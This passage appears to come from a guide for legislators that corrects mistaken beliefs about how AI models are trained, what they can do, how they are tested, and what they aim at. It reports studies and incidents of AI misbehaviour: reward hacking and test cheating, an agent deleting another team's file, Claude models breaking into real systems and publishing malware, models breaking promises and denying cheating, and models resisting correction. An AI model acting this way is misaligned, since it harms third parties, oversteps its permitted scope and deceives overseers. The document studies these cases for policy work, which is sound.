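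*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness. *Replay What Matters* (2026) adds that incomplete unlearning can give a false sense of legal compliance, while excessive unlearning can damage knowledge the model should keep. A deletion order should therefore specify what it requires. It could require a company to exclude certain data from its next training run and to show from its records that it has done so. Until that run, it could require a filter on outputs, tests with reworded and translated questions, and a report on what else the change affected.

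### Responsibility when nobody wrote the rule

After a machine learning system causes serious harm, a legislator may demand to know which programmer intended it. Often no programmer did. An inquiry that looks only for such a person may clear the company, and so may a court if the law requires proof of intent.

Developers are still responsible for how a system behaves, because they choose the training data and the objective, decide which tests to run and release the product. The office could have discovered the problem with the letter filter by testing it on letters from a month when the heating in Harbour Road was working. Mitchell quotes a statement from the "stochastic parrots" researchers: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models. Grady Booch, a software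 engineer who had also corrected Murphy, told The Daily Beast that OpenAI was behaving "most unethically" by not disclosing where its training text came from.

Records of how a system was changed are more useful to an inquiry than a search for one guilty programmer. Suppose a benefits chatbot begins to discourage valid claims after an update. The records might show that one team had started rewarding shorter conversations, that another had seen more claimants give up during tests, and that a manager had approved the release anyway. None of them wrote an instruction to discourage claims, and perhaps none wanted that result, but the inquiry can still ask each of them what they knew and why they went ahead. The records might instead show that someone deliberately trained the chatbot to turn claimants away, so an inquiry should not assume that nobody intended the harm.

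People who understand training equally well can disagree about how much a developer should have foreseen. Some would hold a company liable only for faults that reasonable tests would have revealed. Others would make it pay for any harm its product causes, because it chose to release a system it could not fully predict.

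## Mistaken beliefs about what a model can do

People both underrate and overrate what AI systems can do. Legislators who underrate AI systems may leave dangerous ones untested, and those who overrate them may let a system make decisions that it gets wrong. Lin collected several of these mistaken beliefs from research on users, public debate and scientific publishers' rules for authors. Nobody has counted how many legislators hold them.

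### "It only predicts the next word"

A language model predicts the next word or part of a word, even when it runs an agent that books flights and edits files. It is a mistake to infer from this that the model can't do serious work. Predicting the next line of a correct calculation, for example, is very hard without some process that does the calculation.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems, supplied by physicists, whose answers nobody had published. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions.

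Some of what such systems can do comes from their tools. Lin describes GeneGPT, which lets a language model query biological databases, though the model itself still only predicts tokens. GeneGPT scored 0.83 out of 1 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

A bill might exempt "text prediction software" from safety testing because its drafters think only systems that "reason" need it. Almost every chatbot and agent on the market could then claim the exemption. The drafters could avoid this by basing the bill's scope on what a system can do and which tools it can use.

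### "It gives the average of the internet"

Chatbots often write bland prose. Lin cites research in which stories written with AI help seemed more creative individually but were more similar to each other. This doesn't mean a model can produce only what is typical. If half of its training texts spell a colour "grey" and the other half "gray", it will write one or the other, not something in between. Much of the blandness comes from developers' choices, such as a cautious setting for picking among possible outputs, or post-training that favours generic phrasing.

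A model can still produce rare outputs, and developers can search for them. In FunSearch, another of Lin's examples, a language model proposes mathematical constructions and a separate program scores them. Researchers used it to discover new constructions. This method works best where a program can separate good proposals from bad ones.

An official who believes that a model outputs the average of its training texts might conclude that AI can only repeat what is widely known and so can't help anyone design a new toxin. The official might then cancel the test for that ability. The same belief can make people overrate AI. A ministry might ask a chatbot what citizens think of a pension reform and treat the answer as a cheap opinion poll. But the answer would depend on who wrote the training texts, on the developer's post-training and on how the ministry worded the question. The ministry would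 need a real poll to find out how far the answer was from the public's view.

Lin finds a related error in the rules of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science. Both warn authors that some models learned only from text up to a certain date, so their answers may be incomplete. This is true of a model's weights, but a product with web search can find newer information. On one test of factual questions, adding search results improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, by 32.6% to 49.0%. A rule that had authors report whether the product searched for current sources, and who checked them, would be more helpful.

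### "It copies its training data"

Models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially famous ones, which raises copyright and privacy problems. They also memorise much specialised material. When Chandra and colleagues repeated the physics test without web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, although several of them required detailed formulas from papers it could no longer look up.

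But the papers did not contain the answers to those problems, so the model had to adapt what it had memorised to new cases. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to prepare their problems, so a few answers may have leaked, but that is unlikely to explain 46 correct ones. According to Lin, most outputs recombine patterns from many sources.

Suppose a law required developers to pay an author whenever a model's answer copied that author's text. Most answers don't copy anyone's text, so writers whose work had helped to train the model would get nothing for them. A law that required payment for using a text in training would avoid this problem.

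A university that checks students' work only for matching passages makes a similar mistake, because it will miss an essay that restates someone else's argument in new words. Lin thinks the publishers' warnings about reproduced text have the same weakness. Finding out whether a particular output is a copy requires comparing it with the training data, which often only the developer can do.

### "It remembers everything" and "it remembers nothing"

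There is some truth in both beliefs, because conversations leave a model's weights unchanged but the product around it may store records of them.

A ministry that thinks AI keeps everything users enter might ban its staff from using any AI tool, even one that runs on the ministry's own computers and keeps no logs. The American Psychological Association tells authors that the organisation running a generative AI "will likely have access" to what they enter. That is sensible advice about a public chatbot, but Lin objects that it treats all AI products as if they handled data the same way.

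A ministry that thinks AI remembers nothing, because conversations don't change the model's weights, might let staff paste confidential case files into a public chatbot. But the provider could keep those files in its logs for years, and the developer could use them to train its next model. Before approving a product, the ministry should find out where the product stores information, who can read it, how long it stays there and whether the provider will train on it.

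The belief that AI remembers nothing can also lead testers to underrate a system that takes notes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that don't state their rules or goals, so players have to work out both by experiment. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built agents from a model whose weights anyone can download. As the agents played, they saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, which they used later in the game. The system scored 75.56% on a single graphics card, without its weights being trained on the test games.

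### "The free chatbot I tried shows the limit"

Someone who judges AI by a free chatbot, like the staffer who judged ChatGPT by its recipes, may never have used a leading model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents one model for users' "hardest projects" and another for everyday work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google had at first opened its best model only to selected users. Trying a chatbot is still a good way to learn about that product, and a failure that other people can reproduce is a fact about it.

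Even people with access to a leading model may see only part of what it can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on puzzle games under different set-ups. The model scored 38.6% with a medium setting for how much it reasoned before each move, and 62.7% with the maximum setting. In both cases, the surrounding software carried forward only the notes the model saved. With software that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, the model scored up to 99.9% with the same weights. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, December 2026) reports a score of 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, again only with a special set-up.

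GPT-6 Astra's capabilities depend on its weights and on the tools, memory, instructions and computing time that the deployed system gives it. A question about what it can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies that system.

How well a system performs also depends on the people who use it. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

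A committee whose members have watched a free chatbot fail at a simple task might postpone a bill on AI agents that it should have passed. A health minister who has read only about the 16-point difference might buy the model for every hospital and gain only 2 points. Both the committee and the minister need results from the kind of system and user that the bill or contract will cover.

### "A model brilliant at one task is reliable at the next"

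This is often a reasonable guess about people. A physicist who could solve 49 of those 50 problems would probably admit to not knowing the population of a small town. New AI models also tend to improve on many tests at once, but their abilities are uneven in ways that are hard to predict from experience with people.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures one weakness with a set of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model can answer each question or decline to. The firm then calculates a "hallucination rate":

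hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it answered 59% wrongly and declined the rest. This does not mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its hallucination rate is 24 ÷ 40 = 60%, but it answered only 24% of all the questions wrongly.

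The 49 out of 50 on the physics problems and the 59% come from different models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra also guesses a lot. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its guessing rate at 51% in September, down from 92% for its predecessor.

A third test, GDP.pdf, consists of questions about long professional documents. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion that applies, so an answer that meets eleven of twelve fails. The best scores are only about a third, including the 33.4% reported in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

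| What the figure measures | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to 50 unpublished physics calculations | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |
| Guesses, as a share of factual questions not answered correctly | GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Document tasks in which the answer met every criterion | GPT-6 Astra | 31% |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 33.4% |

A model that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily guess less on the others. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the factual questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guessed more readily than GPT-6 Astra had. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so it answered about 5% of all the questions wrongly. An agency that needs a system to decline to answer rather than guess can therefore choose a model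 that does so more often.

The physics score has limits. Chandra and colleagues tested each system only once, on what they call "turn-the-crank" research problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. In their experience, AI agents are worse at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. One likely reason is that developers can easily reward a model in training for answers that a program can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's view, and understanding what a user wants is harder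 to measure than performance on physics problems.

A minister impressed by the physics result might let the model answer benefit claimants without anyone checking its answers. The ministry should first test it on real claimants' questions, including some that its documents don't answer, and count how often the model declines. It can't rely on a published hallucination rate, because different tests give very different figures. A salesperson could quote 2% for GPT-6 Astra, and a critic could quote 51%. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for the model gave a rate of 4.2% and then, later the same day, 2%.

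Courts have already had to deal with this weakness. After lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* cited nonexistent cases generated by AI, courts began ordering lawyers to disclose or certify their use of it. Lin criticises some of these orders for regulating "AI use" in general rather than the specific risk of fabricated sources. Requiring lawyers to confirm that every cited case exists would address that risk directly.

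Uneven ability also means a silly mistake is poor evidence that a system is harmless. A model that invents a court case may still be able to find a serious flaw in a bank's software.

### "The test found no dangerous ability, so there is none"

A careful test that finds no sign of a capability is useful evidence that the model lacks it, especially if the testers tried hard to find it. But it shows only that the model failed under the conditions of the test. Someone with better tools, better instructions or more time may get better results from the same model, so the test result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

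Before GPT-6 Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games seemed far too hard for AI. In one of them, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game when allowed to keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes software that had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. With this software and no change to its weights, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%.

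The comparison somewhat overstates how well their software did, because they reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Extra effort does not always help, either. On the document test, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at one effort setting and 28.0% at a higher one. Testers looking for a dangerous ability therefore need to try several set-ups and report the best result along with the number of attempts.

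Chance also affects test results. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system 100 times to break into a practice computer network, and the system fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

| True success rate | Chance of 100 failures in 100 trials | Expected successes in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 100,000 |
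| 3% | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 37% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 |

The test all but rules out a success rate of 10% and is fairly strong evidence against 3%. It is only weak evidence against 1%, and a system with a rate of 0.1% would pass it nine times out of ten. A rate of 0.1% would make a benefits chatbot useless, but an attacker who needs only one success and can run the system 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting it.

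These figures also assume that the attacker uses the system exactly as the laboratory did. If the laboratory used one set of instructions and no hacking tools, its 100 failures don't rule out a 50% success rate for an attacker with better instructions and the right tools.

A law might let a developer test a model once before release and then certify it permanently as free of dangerous abilities. The certificate could be out of date within weeks if the developer adds web access or a customer builds an agent around the model. A safer law would require the certificate to list the tools, settings, number of trials and hours of expert effort behind the result, and would require a new test when any of these changes substantially.

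Legislators can also give too much weight to the fact that no amount of testing can prove a model lacks an ability. A law that demanded such proof would ban every model, including those too weak to help an attacker. A regulator has to decide how much doubt to accept for each kind of harm, and can reasonably ask for far more testing of help with biological weapons than of help with evading parking fines. Finding out whether a model with a dangerous ability tends to use it requires different tests.

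## Mistaken beliefs about what a model is aiming at

Whether a model tends to use a dangerous ability depends partly on what it is aiming at, and people use that phrase for four different things. Suppose a ministry has an AI agent repair a payroll program that underpays night staff. The developer trained the agent by rewarding it whenever a program passed its automatic tests, so passing tests was the training objective. The official's instruction is "fix the night-shift error". If the agent makes tests pass by any available means in this job and many others, sometimes by editing the tests, then passing tests is also its learned goal. A conscious wish would be a felt desire to see the tests pass. Nobody has shown that any AI system has such a wish, and the official can predict that the agent may leave the night staff underpaid without assuming it has one.

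| | Where it comes from | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The developer decides what to reward | Read the training records |
| Instruction | A user or company types it | Read the conversation and the standing instructions |
| Learned goal | Training produces it, often without anyone intending it | Change the situation and see which outcome the system still works towards |
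| Conscious wish | Unknown whether any AI system has one | No agreed test exists |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program that learned to run to the right, although its developers had rewarded it for collecting a coin. The paper also reproduces a transcript, chosen because it is striking, in which a user asked a language model for an odd number. The model came across information that an even number would score well, and it disregarded the user's request.

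Nobody has counted how many legislators hold mistaken beliefs about aims, either.

### Aims that the developer did not choose

Developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, for instance by being honest. A legislator may mistake this description of the developer's goal for a description of the actual model.

Training can fail to distinguish a model that aims to do honest work from one that aims to score highly with the grader, the automatic process that rates its outputs during training. If the grader always rewards honest work, both models will behave identically and earn the same score. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, call the second tendency **reward-seeking**, meaning that the model adjusts its behaviour to whatever it believes the grader rewards.

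To tell the two apart, they took versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, that the company had saved at four points in one training run. They made two copies of each version. They trained one copy further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts implying that the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. The other copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

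pull of the grader = (how often the model does X when the grader favours X and the leadership opposes it) − (how often it does X when the leadership favours X and the grader opposes it).

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preferences. The researchers did not state the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might have identified this as a test and adjusted its answers.

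The researchers began with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in computer code. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set those three against each other, the results changed much less during training, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

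In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Broke it after learning the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
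| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An inspector who saw only the results in the third column would have judged the later version safer than the early one. The later version kept its promise more often than the early version when it had learned that honesty earned a reward, but far less often when it had learned that finishing earned a reward.

These figures come from versions that had received no safety training, not from a product. The tasks were mostly short pieces of programming, and the trend comes from a single training run. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results. When the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right one, but it did poorly with a model trained to please users. It gave a clearer result for an open model from OpenAI that another group had trained in a way that led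 it to cheat on programming tests. On one choice of coding style, the average pull of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, a second model trained in the same way, it rose only from 2 to 15.

A law could require developers to publish their models' intended aims, which would help the public hold developers to account. But a regulator who checked only the published aims would learn nothing about what training had produced. The regulator would also need to see how the model behaves when the intended aim conflicts with the one that training rewarded.

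### Harm without malice

Some people accept that a model can have unintended aims but think it would have to be conscious or malicious to act against its developers. A bill based on this belief might cover only "self-aware" systems, and because there is no agreed test for self-awareness, it might never apply to anything.

Cheating on ordinary tasks is a simple counterexample. Researchers call it **reward hacking** when an agent passes the checks on a task but defeats the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion did free up space, and that goal explains it without assuming the agent had a grudge against the other team.

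Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of a security company's tests, lists how often agents cheated across 25 such scenarios. In results published by December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal gives the rate for a third Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as 62.8%. Differences in training could easily produce such a spread within one company, and are a more plausible explanation than Google having built one wicked model and two fairly decent ones.

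Each rate is an average over the scenarios, so a low rate can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. A buyer should look at the rate for the scenario closest to the intended use.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also defines cheating without reference to motive. In its tests of hacking skills, a model cheats if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five models the institute tested cheated, although nobody had told them to.

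Real organisations have suffered from similar behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. They said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

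| Claude model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in PyPI, a public library of programs. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real |
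| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon the task |

Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and, in some cases, had explained away evidence that the internet was real. But it found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. After OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, senators began asking questions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) quotes a letter in which Senator Josh Hawley wrote of "AI models going rogue". If "rogue" means abandoning an assignment, the word doesn't fit the Claude incidents, where the models did harm by persisting with theirs.

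Blaming a malicious machine can also distract from the people responsible for it. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be separately responsible. An inquiry into the Claude incidents should examine both the configuration error and the models' training.

### Safety training and outside filters

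Another common mistaken belief is that safety training adds a layer of censorship to a neutral model, and that the model's owner can simply remove it. Safety training, like all post-training, changes the model's own weights. Lin adds that the model wasn't neutral before safety training either, because it had already absorbed the values and omissions of its pretraining texts. This mistaken belief is largely absent from the publishers' rules that Lin examined, so it may be more common in other debates.

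The picture is partly right, because many products do have removable filters. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In DeepSeek's own app, separate software monitors conversations and interrupts or overwrites answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A university that runs the model on its own computers doesn't get that software, but DeepSeek also trained the model itself to avoid such subjects. Other groups have since retrained or edited the weights so that the model answers these questions while largely keeping its other abilities. Lin concludes that the censorship is partly built into the model but can be removed.

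In its assessment, Anthropic describes a more direct test of what safety training does. It had designed training exercises with impossible tasks, in which the model was rewarded only for accepting that the task was impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and another without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. After the break-ins, the company took a copy from midway through training and trained it with a wider set of these exercises. It then scored each version for biased reasoning, a tendency to argue around evidence or rules, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the chosen Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the copy trained with the wider set of exercises about 2.8.

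These scores come from simulations graded by another AI model. Still, the improvement was in how the model reasoned about obstacles, and a filter that blocks finished answers could not have produced that. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

The tests that led to the break-ins also ran without the anti-hacking filters that Anthropic puts on its products. The company estimates that the filters on one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Filters are therefore valuable, but a regulator needs to know whether a good test result came from the filters or from the weights. A result that came from the filters doesn't apply to a customer who receives the model without them. As with the benefits chatbot's wrong deadline, the developer can check by running the tests with and without the filters.

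A minister might also order a company to supply the police with a version that has "the safety layer switched off". The company could remove the filters in an afternoon, but changing the trained behaviour would take more training. That training could alter other things the model does, and the police would need new tests of the result.

### What a model says about its aims

If a committee asked a chatbot whether it would ever deceive users, the chatbot would probably give a polite, reassuring answer. Developers reward such answers in post-training, so the answer mainly shows that this training worked. It is weak evidence of what the system will do when honesty interferes with a task.

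According to Constantin, most of the models that cheated in the UK tests would not admit it when asked. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a late version of o3 promised its supervisor never to use the editing tool, then used it anyway and did not tell the user.

Anthropic replayed the record of the incident to Mythos 5, stopping at various points to add a question. When Anthropic asked whether the model's actions might be doing real harm, the model acknowledged that they might be in 13% of its answers. The figure rose to 27% when Anthropic assured it that the answer was a private note. At one point, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it wrote that the figure was "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less. Across many such exchanges, the model withdrew its admission 56% of the time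 and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

Some of these answers contradict each other, so they can't all be accurate, but they can still be useful to investigators. Anthropic's researchers relied heavily on what the model wrote while it worked, but they compared these statements with its actions and with what it did when they changed the evidence. A government department buying an AI system could also check the model's statements against its behavior. A supplier's questionnaire might include the model's own statement that it respects confidentiality. The department would learn more by giving the system a task that it can't finish without opening a confidential file, and seeing whether it stops.

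### Why goals matter in software

A model is software, but that does not mean it will fail the way a faulty calculator does. A legislator who assumes it will may regulate only its error rate. Someone who has heard too many stories about scheming machines may make a similar mistake and insist that a model is only software, with no aims worth discussing.

An ordinary fault and a learned goal lead to different predictions about what happens after a setback. If a clerk catches a letter in the wrong pile and moves it, the letter filter doesn't try to move it back. In a run of 1,881 actions, Mythos 5 used hundreds trying to open the accounts it needed, and when one approach failed it tried another. Someone could have predicted this by expecting it to keep working towards the flag, but not by expecting random errors.

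Safety tests for agents should therefore include tasks that the agent can't complete within the rules. Anthropic has added a simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Newer models are not always safer in this respect. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Both sets of tests were simulated, so the rates may differ on real systems.

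### The dispute over mental language

Words such as "goal" and "belief" come from descriptions of people, and some researchers think their colleagues use them too freely about AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that humans did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they seldom calculated how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

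Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Many rely on striking anecdotes or lack a control condition. Some put a model in an elaborate story where blackmail is almost the only way to reach its goal, then report that it blackmails. Others give the model contradictory instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut down, and describe its inconsistent behavior as resistance to shutdown. They suggest testing the same contradiction in a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while giving it information that another is better. The model may behave just as inconsistently, but nobody would find that alarming.

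They also argue that a model can play many characters, as an actor might play a gangster on stage. We can infer little from the performance about what the actor wants or does at home. But they do not dismiss the risk of scheming, and they accept that it may be reasonable to define mental terms by how a system functions.

The usual defence of talking about a machine's goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person playing against a chess computer can rarely work out what its circuits will do, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett called this strategy the **intentional stance** and argued that it is justified when it predicts behaviour reliably. Summerfield and colleagues use the same term for people's habit of seeing beliefs and desires in anything that behaves a little like a person. Either the strategy or the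 habit can lead someone to say "the agent wants to pass the tests". To judge whether that is a good description, one has to compare its predictions with those of a more mundane explanation.

Højmark and colleagues made such a comparison in the o3 experiment. They hypothesised what training would do, swapped the preferences as a control and counted the results. They used "belief" to mean something in the model that, when altered, changes the model's behaviour. This definition requires no view about consciousness.

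More recent experiments only partly support describing models as having goals. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, with plans registered in advance. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. We would expect this of agents that aim at acceptance. But when Vaid changed only the label, so that the record showed the cheat as rejected, most agents still copied it. Imitation explains this better, since an agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to copy a rejected cheat.

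### Testing the descriptions on the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, Anthropic explained the break-ins mainly as operational failures and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. By then it had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident many times with altered evidence, and the results help distinguish between four descriptions of what the model was doing.

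| Description | What it predicts | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| It believed it was in a simulation and would have spared real targets | Signs that the internet is real will make it stop | At one point, such signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, as before |
| It was hostile to its developers | It will hide its actions or pursue ends of its own | No sign of either |
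| It was working towards the flag | It will try other routes after a setback | It did so for hundreds of actions |
| It tended to continue whatever it was already doing | A reminder of the rules will lose force as the model carries on | It stopped in 90% of replays straight after a reminder, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier |

Some evidence supports the first description. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never published the malicious software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. The model could also recognise evidence that the systems were real. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each result from the incident separately, judged 79% of them to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly said so at only about 1% of its actions.

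Summerfield and colleagues' warning therefore applies well to the word "believed" in Anthropic's first account, which relied on the model's own words. Describing the model as working towards the flag works better because it predicts the long series of attempts. But a well-timed reminder usually stopped the model, so it would not pursue the flag in all circumstances. The last two descriptions are compatible and predict the same thing for most of the run.

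All this comes from one incident, and from the company that built the model. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The AI Security Institute was more cautious about a separate incident in its own tests, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The institute was unsure how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario" (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

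Legislators investigating such an incident will want to ask whether the AI knew what it was doing. They may not get a clear answer, because Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Legislators can more easily find out what would have stopped the agent. For Mythos 5, the answers include a properly isolated network, the filters that the company had turned off for the test, and a plain statement that the target was real.

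## How people give up a mistaken model

An official who thinks programmers write a chatbot's answers can hear the correct account, repeat it accurately and still believe the old one. Educational psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in students learning science. They call learning that reorganises existing beliefs **conceptual change**, and distinguish it from adding a fact to those beliefs. For example, an official who accepts that a chatbot's behaviour comes from training also has to rethink what the source code contains and what an inspector can find in it.

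### Four conditions for changing a belief

Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, proposed four conditions for replacing a mistaken idea. The learner has to be dissatisfied with the existing idea, and the new one has to be intelligible and plausible. The new idea also has to be fruitful, meaning that it helps with problems the old one could not solve.

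An official used to tax software has little reason to be dissatisfied with the belief that someone wrote the rule. An adviser could describe a case that the belief can't explain, such as the letter filter's preference for Harbour Road. The correct account may still fail the other conditions. "Training adjusts the weights" is unintelligible to someone who doesn't know what a weight is, and implausible to someone who can't see how adjusting numbers could produce an essay. The account becomes fruitful when the official can use it to decide what to ask a supplier for.

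*Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology* (Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik, 2023) points out that these conditions describe when people change their minds but not what happens in the mind when they do. Later researchers added social and emotional causes. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) notes, for example, that a person may look at new evidence on climate change because a respected friend has changed position.

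Dissatisfaction with a mental model is hard to create because people often don't notice the gaps in it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how each one worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the **illusion of explanatory depth**. An adviser could ask an official to explain how a programmer would write a rule for every question that a citizen might type into a chatbot. The official might see that nobody could, but would still need the correct explanation. Without it, the official might decide that the chatbot had taught itself.

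### Theories, fragments and categories

Researchers disagree about what a mistaken model is made of, and so about how to correct it.

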